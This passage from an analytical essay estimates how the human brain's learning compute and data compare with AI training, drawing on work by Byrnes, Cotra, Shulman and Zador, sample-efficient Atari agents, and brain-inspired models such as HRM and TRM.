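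Byrnes's estimate of a "couple weeks" with more hardware is also optimistic. At 40% of full speed, ten H100s perform about 5e21 FLOP in two weeks, as much as a brain running at 8e12 FLOP/s does in 20 years. Byrnes assumes that training will go at least 100 times faster than a childhood, but at 100 times the speed, 20 years would still take ten weeks. Finishing in two weeks would require a speed-up of about 500 times.

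He expects the speed-up to come from faster serial processing, running many experiences in parallel, and leaving out human inefficiencies. Only the last of these reduces the total computation. The first two finish the same computation sooner by using faster chips or more of them. Parallel training also requires a way to combine what the copies learn, which has no equivalent in children.

Byrnes guesses that running the brain's algorithm directly would cut the compute needed a hundredfold. A full upbringing would then take about 6e20 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 could finish in three months even at 8.3e13 FLOP/s. But he had treated that saving as a safety margin, and the training times in the 2025 essay use up part of it, so they are less certain than his figure for the brain.

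The discrepancy matters little for who could train such a system, since a group that can get ten H100s for two weeks can probably get them for six months. It matters more for how fast the work would go, because a team that waits six months for each result corrects its mistakes much more slowly than one that waits two weeks. Byrnes thinks developers would speed up the algorithm early on, because nobody would wait for a year-long run to finish when a few months of engineering could shorten it.

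### Training against running

Byrnes's ratio of 20 to 1 compares an engineer's upbringing with a year of the engineer's work. The brain runs at much the same rate during both, so the ratio is just the length of the upbringing in years.

Karnofsky's ratio of several hundred million comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where he asks how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run. He assumes that training takes 1e30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 1e14 FLOP/s. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

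He adapted both inputs from projections in Cotra's report, for a scenario in which the AI arrives around 2036. His training figure is ten times the compute she expected to be available by then, and his figure for running the AI is a tenth of her central estimate. Together, these choices make the ratio 100 times as large as her central figures for 2036 would give.

Language models that already exist have much lower ratios. On Cotra's count, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one. If a model works at ten tokens a second, which Cannell takes as the speed of human thought, it produces about 320 million tokens a year. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, so its ratio is about 3,000 to 1. Cannell guesses that GPT-4 had 1,000 lifetimes of data at 10 billion tokens each, which would make its ratio about 100,000 to 1. (A model that writes out long chains of reasoning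 produces more tokens for the same work, which lowers the ratio.)

More recently, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, projected in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. If training occupied those resources for three months, every million copies would add 2.5 million to 25 million to the ratio.

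Model size cancels out of this calculation because a larger model needs proportionally more compute both to train on each token and to run. This leaves the amount of training data divided by the amount of text in a year's work. The gap between 20 and 100,000 therefore mainly reflects a difference in data efficiency, and is not separate evidence that the brain needs less compute.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, offers an evolutionary explanation for why people learn from so little data. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he started from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers derived from language models. These laws describe how large a model should be, and how much data it should train on, for a given amount of compute. Shulman said that under these laws, a model the size of a human brain should get "many millions of years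 of education".

A rough calculation supports his view. A common rule of thumb from that research is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses counts as a parameter, the brain should train on 2e15 tokens, which would take about 6 million years at ten tokens a second.

No animal can wait that long, because it may die before it benefits from its education. Shulman's example is a small animal with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If childhood lasted 30 months instead of 3, only about one in a thousand of these animals would survive to use what they had learned. A developer who trains a model for ten times as long pays only about ten times as much. Natural selection would therefore tend to favor large brains and short educations in animals.

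If Shulman is right, the brain's learning algorithm is better than human performance suggests, because people get much less training than the scaling laws imply is optimal. A computer running the same algorithm could train a smaller network for longer, or keep training past the adult level. A small group might then reach human ability with little compute, while a large company could use the same method to far exceed it.

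Byrnes thinks there is "probably a kernel of truth" in this explanation but doubts that it is most of the answer, partly because he thinks the brain's memory capacity is far too small. If that capacity is 10 to 100 gigabytes, as he estimates, and each parameter takes one byte, the rule of thumb gives 600 to 6,000 years of training. That is far less than 6 million years but still 30 to 300 times as long as an upbringing, so his objection weakens Shulman's explanation but does not rule it out.

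Byrnes also points out that people's skills tend to plateau, whereas a learner that had seen far too little data should keep improving, though he admits that ageing complicates this evidence. His most important doubt is whether the scaling laws apply to the cortex at all. They were fitted to transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, and he thinks the cortex learns too differently for them to hold even approximately. Nobody has measured a scaling law for brains, so the estimate of millions of years extrapolates from transformers to a different kind of learner.

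### Words, thoughts and sensory data

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 20. The daily figure is illustrative, since some children hear more than others and reading adds to the total. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 225 billion words, which is about 2,000 times as many. If Cannell's guess of 10 trillion tokens for GPT-4 is right, its training set was nearly 70,000 times the child's total, and newer training sets may well be larger.

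Other ways of counting give smaller gaps. Cotra equates GPT-3's training data with 100 lifetimes, which implies 3 billion tokens per lifetime, far more than anyone hears or reads. Cannell's figure is higher, at 10 billion, because he counts at the pace of thought, even when a person isn't hearing or reading anything. By that measure, GPT-3 trained on about 30 lifetimes of data. He puts it at about 50, but that discrepancy is tiny compared with the difference between counting thoughts and counting words.

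By Cannell's measure, the compute gap can be smaller than the data gap. A brain running at 1e14 FLOP/s and thinking ten tokens a second uses 1e13 FLOP per token. GPT-4's training used about 2e12 FLOP per token, a fifth as much. GPT-4 may have had 1,000 times the data of a 30-year upbringing, but on these figures it used only about 200 times the compute. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, the same data gap means GPT-4 used about 20 times the compute.

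According to Cannell, the same compute can train a brain-sized model for one human lifetime or a model 100 times smaller for much longer. Developers have plentiful text and limited memory on their chips, so they choose the smaller model. A brain needs few resources for each synapse but has little time to learn. Cannell also wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had far more stored knowledge than any person but seemed to lack much of a human expert's fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

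The data gap reverses if we count everything that reaches the senses. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total. If each fibre carries ten bits a second, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day receives about 1e15 bytes through the eyes by the age of 20. GPT-4's ten trillion training tokens, at two bytes each, come to 2e13 bytes. On this count, the person receives about 50 times as much data as GPT-4, before adding sound and touch.

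The raw bit count exaggerates how much there is to learn, because one moment's view is nearly the same as the next. People blind from birth miss almost all of this input and still become competent adults, so most of it can't be essential to general intelligence. Byrnes's estimate of memory suggests the same thing. At 100 bits a second, a rate he considers generous, a person keeps one bit for every 200,000 arriving through the eyes in this example. But people may still learn from the input they discard, and a count of words leaves out all such learning. A child can predict how a falling cup will move, compare the prediction with what happens, and keep only the correction.

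## Did evolution already pay for the brain's efficiency?

Counting an upbringing's computation from birth leaves out the about 600 million years of natural selection that produced the newborn's brain. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that animals learn quickly because their brains are already highly structured at birth. If he is right, an upbringing is more like the last stage of a very long training run than the whole of one. An AI that started without the inherited structure would have to get it some other way.

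### Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation

Cotra's "evolution anchor" is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems have ever done. She multiplies the time since the first neurons by the rate at which animals were computing. Neurons appeared about 6e8 years ago, which she rounds to 1e16 seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor over that period was something like a nematode, a tiny worm. About 1e21 nematodes are alive at any time, and she allows each one 1e4 FLOP/s, since the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses:

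(1e16 seconds) × (1e21 animals) × (1e4 FLOP/s per animal) = 1e41 FLOP

The worms' combined rate is 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each come to 7e24, slightly less, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none. The total is 1e17 times Cotra's figure for one human lifetime and 200 trillion times the training compute of Grok 4. (Astral Codex Ten gives the anchor as 1e45, which is not Cotra's figure.)

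Cotra gave this anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. The anchor assumes that engineers' methods are hardly better than natural selection starting from a few dozen randomly connected cells, and AI had already done much better than that. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with about 1e23 FLOP. Evolution used that much compute in a hundredth of a second, so under the anchor's assumption AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

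She also saw ways the search could use less computation. Wild populations are as large as their habitat allows, which is probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs. Survival is a noisy test of intelligence, and an engineer could test for intelligence directly. She gave about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need even more computation than the anchor.

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that the figure may be much too low. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so rerunning evolution would mean simulating the surroundings as well as the brains. He doesn't know how detailed the simulation would need to be. His low example is the video game Minecraft, at about 5e11 FLOP/s, and his high one is a planet with a realistic atmosphere. A supercomputer built for weather and climate work performs 6e16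 FLOP/s.

Running either machine for 1e16 seconds would barely change the total, since even the supercomputer would add only 6e32 FLOP. But the anchor includes only 1e4 FLOP/s per worm, and simulating the soil around a worm could easily take more. Sempere's objection is therefore serious if each animal needs its own detailed surroundings, but minor if a crude shared world is enough.

In a draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to check the total using the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. They converted energy into FLOP at the rate of the human brain or the human body, and got upper limits of 6e40 and 2e40. These are close to Cotra's figure, but I would not rely on them. At 1e15 FLOP/s for 20 watts, 6e40 FLOP takes less than a millionth of the sunlight that has reached Earth since the first neurons, so the limit holds only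 if almost none of the remaining sunlight could have powered computation.

All of these totals are for a search that succeeded. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the common argument that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence because blind evolution managed it. The argument doesn't account for an observation selection effect, since observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion, 1e41 FLOP is the compute used on the planet where it did, and anyone repeating the search from scratch should expect to need about 1e50 FLOP.

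Other animals give some evidence about how lucky Earth was. In slides on the same problem, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all became intelligent after their lines split from an ancestor resembling a flatworm. Evolving that much intelligence from such an ancestor therefore looks fairly easy. Earth could still have been lucky in the final step to human intelligence, or in the ancestor itself, if its nervous system was unusually easy to extend.

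Nobody could rerun evolution soon. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Shulman and Bostrom's view that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

### Finding a design and using it

A child inherits the results of evolution without repeating the search, and developers can reuse software in the same way. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, after thousands of people had worked on neural networks for decades. A company that trains a language model today pays for the training run but not for those decades of research.

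If the brain's design can be written down like this, the first group may need a lot of resources to find it, but later groups will need only the compute for one lifetime of learning. This holds whether the first group copied the design from neuroscience or rediscovered it by experiment. The amount of compute evolution used is therefore mainly evidence about when somebody will find the design, and only weak evidence about how much compute training will take afterwards.

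Finding the design could still take too much compute. Cotra's "genome anchor" treats the genome as a set of 7.5e8 parameters, one per byte, that an automated search has to learn. Testing a design for a learner requires letting it learn, so she assumes that each trial lasts about five years of simulated experience on average. With one trial per parameter and a model running at 1e16 FLOP/s, her central assumption, the search would take about 1e33 FLOP. That is 100 million times less compute than evolution used, but 2 million times more than it took to train Grok 4. Once found, however, the design would fit on a memory stick, and anyone with a copy could train a model from it with the compute of a single lifetime.

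### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so carries two bits, which gives the whole genome about 750 megabytes. Even if the entire genome were used only to specify the brain's 1e14 synapses, it would have one bit for about every 17,000 synapses.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that listing the connections of the human cortex would take at least 1e15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, holds 2e8 bits, while a complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons takes only about 9e4.

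The human genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram of the cortex, a mismatch that Zador, who also worked on the 2024 study, calls the "genomic bottleneck". The genome must instead contain rules for growing the wiring. A simple rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size. Other rules connect cells by matching chemical markers on their surfaces, or repeat the same small circuit many times.

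The bottleneck also limits inherited knowledge. If an adult brain stores 10 to 100 gigabytes, as Byrnes estimates, the entire genome could supply at most 7.5% of that, and perhaps less than 1%, so people must learn most of what they know.

A genome of a few hundred megabytes can still specify the brain's architecture (which regions exist and how they connect), the rules by which synapses change, the signals that make some outcomes rewarding, and the timetable of development. It can also encode some specific skills. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of hatchling turtles heading for the sea and mice reacting to a looming shape.

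An inherited skill saves the learner the compute needed to acquire that skill, whereas an inherited improvement to the learning rule reduces the compute needed to learn everything afterwards. An engineer can train the turtle's instinct into a system, but without the better learning rule, training takes more compute throughout.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through a bottleneck. They used a large artificial network to represent the brain and a far smaller one to represent the genome. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, fitted the small network to the resulting connections, used the small network to generate a new large one, and repeated the cycle.

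The first task was recognising handwritten digits. The large network had about 600,000 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A "genome" 322 times smaller produced a network that scored 94% before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, the score was still 79%. On a harder task, sorting small colour photographs into ten categories, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% for a fully trained network.

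This supports Zador's view that a small genome can encode real ability. The compressed networks started further along the same learning curve but did not learn any faster, so the inheritance saved only the early part of training. The results on new tasks were mixed. A genome fitted to digits slightly slowed the learning of clothing categories. In a move from photographs to pictures of house numbers, genome-generated early layers worked better than direct copies of the trained layers, but genome-generated final layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.

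If human inheritance were mostly a head start like this, Byrnes's training estimate would need only a modest addition. Cotra mentions the same possibility, in which a model catches up with a baby through a fixed amount of extra learning at the start. The experiment can't show whether evolution also found a better learning rule, because the researchers used the same standard training method throughout. Its compression was also hundreds of times milder than the brain's.

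### What people bring to a new game

A prior is what a learner assumes before it starts learning. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on priors by removing familiar cues from a game. Players received no instructions and had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or shortest solution, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

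| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
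| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual cues about objects masked | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random. Many gave up, so the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the route.

To check whether the altered games were simply harder, the researchers tried similar changes on a smaller game with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of the changes made no difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network has a built-in assumption that similar things look alike.

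Priors clearly explain much of the human advantage, but these results don't support the claim some people make that priors explain all of it. In a preliminary game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, a ratio of roughly 1,300. At the same pace, 20 minutes of play is about 60,000 actions, still about 65 times fewer than the agent used on an easier game. However, the 20-minute average is probably too low because play was limited to 30 minutes and some players quit. The players also still had some priors, such as knowing that things fall and that the left arrow means left.

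It is also unclear how much of this knowledge came from evolution. People have to learn that keys open doors, for example. Dubey and colleagues note that babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Players did worst without the priors that appear earliest. The notion of an object may well be innate, but the lifetime estimate already includes the compute used to learn anything after birth, even in the first weeks.

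Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, ran the reverse experiment by giving a machine human-like priors. Their program, EMPA, starts with the concepts of objects, agents, goals and physical contact. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what has happened in a game so far. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets. EMPA explores by bringing together objects it has not yet seen touch, and plans by simulating the game under the most probable rules.

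The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They scored each player by the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning system without such priors, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the others.

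EMPA had help that people did not. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and the games were written in the same language EMPA used for its candidate rules, so the correct rules were always among the candidates. EMPA's score also measures only data efficiency, because it counts steps in the game and not the computation used to simulate what might happen next.

It is encouraging for Byrnes that a small team wrote these priors by hand and gained a factor of a thousand or more on many games. Tsividis and colleagues attribute the human versions to "evolution, development and culture", but the programmers did not have to repeat any of these processes. However, nobody has a comparable language for describing the real world, which is discouraging for him.

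### Could a small team find the settings?

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes mostly rejects the view that evolution, like a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes, filled the brain with machinery that programmers will struggle to reproduce. He accepts that intelligence depends on some finely tuned details, such as the network's architecture and its hyperparameters (settings like the speed of learning), but he thinks a small team of programmers might find them by experimenting. The team would not have to match the brain exactly, either. People have evolved very little since science began, so the brain's settings are probably not the best ones for doing science.

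By his own figures, each full training run would take 2e22 FLOP, so a thousand attempts would use as much compute as training GPT-4. A large company could easily afford that. A team with ten H100s would need eight weeks per run and could make only six or seven attempts a year, so it would have to do most of its tuning on much shorter runs and hope that the settings still worked at full length.

Cotra was sceptical that researchers could quickly design anything as compact as the genome. Such a design would control a brain-sized computation with 7.5e8 parameters, less than a millionth as many per unit of computation as an ordinary neural network has. She thought researchers would have to either understand how the genome builds a brain or invent something equally good without that understanding. However, she was considering what they could achieve within two to five years of 2020, and Byrnes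 allows much longer.

They disagree most about how many of the genome's details matter. Byrnes would be wrong if learning depended on thousands of separately evolved settings that all have to be right together, because a few dozen full attempts could not find them. Neuroscientists could find signs of this, such as different areas of the cortex using many different learning rules instead of one rule with minor adjustments. Engineers would see it if settings tuned on short runs of a promising brain-like algorithm kept failing on long ones.

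He would also be wrong about small teams if somebody found the design only through an automated search on the scale of Cotra's genome anchor, even if training from the finished design took as little compute as he expects. If researchers keep failing to find any such design, evidence against his view would build only slowly, since he allows up to 25 years for the new paradigm to arrive.

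## What might let the brain learn from so little?

Researchers have proposed at least eight features of the brain that might explain how people learn from so little experience, and engineers have built versions of most of them. Some save data, and others save computation or energy. Several save data by using more compute on each example, much as a chess player can learn more from one game by analysing it for an evening.

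Byrnes's claim is about compute, so features that only reduce the data needed are not enough to support it. Some of the brain's methods must also reduce the number of operations if training is to take a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### Planning and replay

A world model predicts what will happen if the learner takes a particular action. Rats that have explored a maze without reward go quickly to food once an experimenter adds it, which suggests they had already learned the layout. An animal with such a model can try out a plan without the risk of acting on it.

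MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, does this for games. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers, and another predicts how that list will change after each possible move. The program uses these predictions to search ahead, extending the most promising sequences of moves. It then trains itself to propose the moves that the search favoured, so the next search starts from better guesses.

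Replay lets a learner get more out of past experience. As a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus (a region important for memory) fire in a particular order. During sleep, they fire again in a similar order, many times faster, and neuroscientists think this helps the rest of the brain learn from the day's events. Game-playing programs use a simpler version, storing their past play and repeatedly training on random samples of it.

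Planning and replay both let an agent learn from less data, but they use more compute. Researchers therefore measure an agent's replay ratio, the number of times it adjusts its network for each move it makes.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 moves in each of 26 video games. That is 111 minutes per game at normal speed, about as long as the professional tester who set the human scores was given to practise. A score of 0% means the agent did no better than random play, and 100% means it matched the tester.

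*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a modified MuZero and the first agent to beat the tester's average on this benchmark. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results for BBF, which does no planning. The table compares both with DQN, DeepMind's 2015 agent. An update is one adjustment of the network, using a batch of samples from past play.

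| Agent | Play per game | Mean score | Median score | Updates per move | Samples per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 925 hours | 220% | 96% | 0.25 | 8 |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% | 1.2 | 307 |
| BBF | 2 hours | 225% | 92% | 8 | 256 |

The newer agents needed about 500 times less play than DQN but trained on each moment of it more than 30 times as often. EfficientZero also used a lot of compute for planning. It drew about 31 million samples over a training run and ran a new search from 99% of them, simulating 50 moves each time. That comes to at least 1.5 billion simulated moves, or 15,000 for every real one. No human player could imagine that many, so other things must also help people learn these games quickly, including the priors that Dubey and colleagues measured.

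A method can use more compute per example without using more compute overall. BBF trained on about 26 million samples, compared with 400 million for DQN. However, it made each layer of its network four times as wide, which multiplies the arithmetic per sample by up to 16 and may cancel most of the saving.

According to Schwarzer and colleagues, EfficientZero trains in about 8.5 hours on four GPUs and 512 processor cores. BBF takes ten hours on half of an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that can perform about 3e14 FLOP/s. That is equivalent to five hours on a whole A100, or at most 6e18 FLOP. At Byrnes's upper limit, a brain performs about 7e17 FLOP in two hours of play, so BBF used at most eight times as much. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain would have used slightly more than BBF. The comparison is not fair, because the human player starts with decades of learning and does better on more than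 half the games. But it does not suggest that deep learning must use thousands of times more compute than a brain to learn from the same amount of play.

#### Where the gains came from

DQN's successors became more data-efficient partly through simple changes to their settings. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, estimated that the amount of play needed to reach a given median score halved every 10 to 18 months. In 2019, two of the best results with very little data came from changing the settings of essentially the same algorithm that researchers had first tested in 2017.

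Training more on the same data can backfire because a network may fit its early experience too closely. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) solved much of this problem by periodically resetting some or all of the network's parameters. This let them use about ten times as many updates as usual, and scores rose significantly. BBF resets part of its network every 40,000 updates and relearns from its stored play.

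EfficientZero's largest gain came from better training signals. MuZero learns its world model from rewards and estimates of future success, which carry little information about what is on the screen. Ye and colleagues also trained the model to predict its own description of the next screen, a list of at least a few hundred numbers. When they removed this change, the mean score fell from 194% to 88% and the median from 109% to 34%. BBF, an agent that never plans, trains on a very similar task, so learning to predict what comes next seems to help even without planning.

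#### What the averages leave out

EfficientZero beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games, and BBF did so on 12. In Breakout, where the player knocks down a wall with a ball, EfficientZero scored about 14 times the human level, which accounts for more than a quarter of its mean score. In Private Eye, a detective game, it scored 97 points to the tester's 69,571.

Later agents' scores are still uneven across games. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) improved on the original with a smaller search, and in mid-2025 *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still described it as the best on the benchmark. *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which learns a world model but doesn't search ahead, reached a mean of 157% of the human level and a median of 71%. Another agent that doesn't search ahead, in *NASDAQ* (2026), scored six times the human level at Boxing but about 14% of it at Alien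 and 7% at BattleZone.

### Curiosity and innate rewards

Children choose much of their own data, as when a baby repeatedly drops a spoon to see what happens. A learner that picks informative experiences needs fewer of them. Curiosity can also save compute, because the learner processes less uninformative material.

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. An untrained agent that moves at random will almost never get across in 100,000 moves, so it has no reward to learn from. DreamerV3, a strong world-model agent, scored zero, while the human tester scored about 30. *DyMoDreamer* added a fixed chance of random moves and scored 6.4.

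Engineers can imitate curiosity by rewarding an agent for reaching situations it predicts poorly. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI used a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, and beat the average human score. But their agent still learned slowly, needing nearly 2 billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play. An agent that seeks surprises may also keep watching something unpredictable and useless, such as television static.

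EMPA, the program with hand-written priors, explored far more efficiently, but its method depends on a built-in concept of objects. Curiosity may therefore help a learner most when it has useful priors.

Byrnes and the researcher Adam Marblestone emphasise something else the brain inherits, a large set of specific reward signals. In 2016 Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that different parts of the brain learn from different training signals, and that these signals change as a child develops. For example, a crude innate detector can turn a newborn's eyes towards faces, and the cortex can then learn faces in detail. The detector takes up little room in the genome but directs a great deal of learning.

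Such signals could save data and compute and would take little compute to run, but they are hard to find. Engineers already use a limited version when they reward a robot for partial progress towards a goal. OpenAI similarly trained OpenAI Five to play the strategy game Dota 2 by rewarding it for events such as gaining gold as well as for winning. Yet Schwarzer and colleagues note that a person would need tens of thousands of years to play as much as OpenAI Five did, so the extra rewards clearly did not make it as data-efficient as a human. The brain's rewards may be much better designed, but nobody has written down a full set and trained an AI on it.

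### More synapses than stored knowledge

If Byrnes is right that an adult stores 10 to 100 gigabytes, the brain has roughly 100 to 1,000 synapses for every bit it stores. This spare capacity could help it learn, because a large network can represent many possible explanations at once, and a few examples may be enough to strengthen a good one. Larger language models also tend to need less text to reach a given accuracy.

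Processing each example takes more compute in a larger network, so enlarging the network is another way to save data by using more compute. BBF illustrates this, but it also shows that size alone isn't enough. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of SR-SPR, the agent they based BBF on, its performance peaked at one to two times the usual width and then collapsed. BBF kept improving up to about four times the usual width, helped by stronger resets and a penalty on large parameters.

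The brain may use spare capacity to learn from less data while avoiding some of the extra computation that capacity would require, because most of its synapses are inactive at any moment.

### Sparse activity and local learning

The low firing rate of cortical neurons saves energy. It also saves operations on hardware that can skip inactive neurons, though GPUs are poor at skipping them. Sparse activity does not by itself reduce how much experience a learner needs.

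Mainstream AI already uses a coarser kind of sparsity. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This saves compute on ordinary GPUs because the chip can skip whole blocks instead of scattered individual connections.

Spiking language models are closer to the brain in that their units add up incoming signals and send a pulse only when the total crosses a threshold. SpikeGPT, a 2023 model, had 216 million parameters, about an eight-hundredth as many as GPT-3. Its developers estimated that it could use about 20 times fewer operations on a chip designed for pulses. SpikingBrain, from a Chinese team in 2025, has versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, and its developers reported results comparable to those of some open transformer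 models. But they built it by converting a transformer that another developer had already trained, then trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, so SpikingBrain's total training compute should include the compute used to train the original model. These models are evidence that pulses may reduce the computation needed to run language models, but they provide much less evidence about training one from scratch.

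The brain probably also learns differently from an artificial network. Standard networks learn by backpropagation, which passes error signals backwards through every layer to work out how to change each parameter. The computer has to store every layer's activity to do this. As far as anyone knows, a synapse mostly has access to the activity of the two cells it connects and to some chemical signals that many cells share.

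Predictive coding is one theory of how local learning could work. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, and the network adjusts its activity until the prediction errors are as small as possible. Each connection then changes according to the nearby error. Since no layer has to wait for a signal from the far end of the network, this kind of learning could save memory and energy on suitable hardware.

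Predictive coding often takes more compute than backpropagation on a GPU, because the network may need many rounds of adjustment for each example, where backpropagation needs one pass forwards and one back. It has matched backpropagation on small image tasks, but researchers have struggled to train very deep networks with it. In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues reported that letting activity settle before changing the connections can reduce interference between old and new learning, so the network needs less data. Their experiments used networks far smaller than a modern language model.

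### Learning without retraining

People can learn a new language at 40 without having to relearn what they were taught in school. An artificial neural network trained on something new tends to lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers commonly avoid this by mixing old data with the new or by training a fresh model on all of it.

Continual learning would save compute whenever a model's knowledge has to grow. If a developer adds ten equal batches of data one at a time and retrains from scratch after each addition, the training runs process 55 batches in total, while a perfect continual learner would process ten. The saving applies only across a sequence of training runs, and the first run takes as much compute as before.

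In 2017 DeepMind researchers reduced forgetting by making a network's most important parameters harder to change. One network could then learn several Atari games in sequence, although it did not do as well as a separate network for each game. Replay also reduces forgetting, but it requires storing old experience and training on it again. BBF relies completely on replay to recover from its repeated resets, and a person has no such recordings to train on.

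### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The most widely discussed recent test of a brain-inspired design is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from a 2025 paper of the same name by Wang, Li and colleagues. It is based on three features of the brain: brain areas form a hierarchy, work at different speeds, and send signals back as well as forward. HRM has a fast network that works on details and a slow one that sets the overall direction. After the fast network takes several steps, the slow one updates once, and the fast one starts again from the new direction.

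HRM has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples for each kind of puzzle. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to another grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. HRM also solved difficult Sudokus and mazes on which the language models in the comparison scored zero.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM independently and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. HRM's developers had not seen the hidden puzzles, so overfitting to the public ones does not fully explain the 32% score.

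HRM's hierarchy contributed little to its score. When testers replaced its two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score stayed within about five percentage points of the original, even though they had not tuned the transformer. HRM also used more compute than the transformer, which may explain part of the difference.

Most of the improvement came from an outer loop, in which the model tries to improve its own draft answer. A single round of revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in a single pass.

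The other important factor was that HRM trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on the test answers. When the testers removed all other puzzles from the training data, HRM still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% when everything was included. HRM identifies each puzzle by a learned label instead of reading the examples when it answers, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose label was missing from training. A person can attempt a new puzzle without such preparation. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same procedure to allow comparison with earlier models of this kind, so its scores have the same limitation.

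#### A smaller model without the biology

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept the repeated revision used in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and dropped most of its other features. The simplified Tiny Recursive Model has a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0% on the same public sets. It reached 87.4% on Sudoku, and adding HRM's features back lowered that score.

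| Version | Accuracy on difficult Sudokus |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| With two separate networks | 82.4% |
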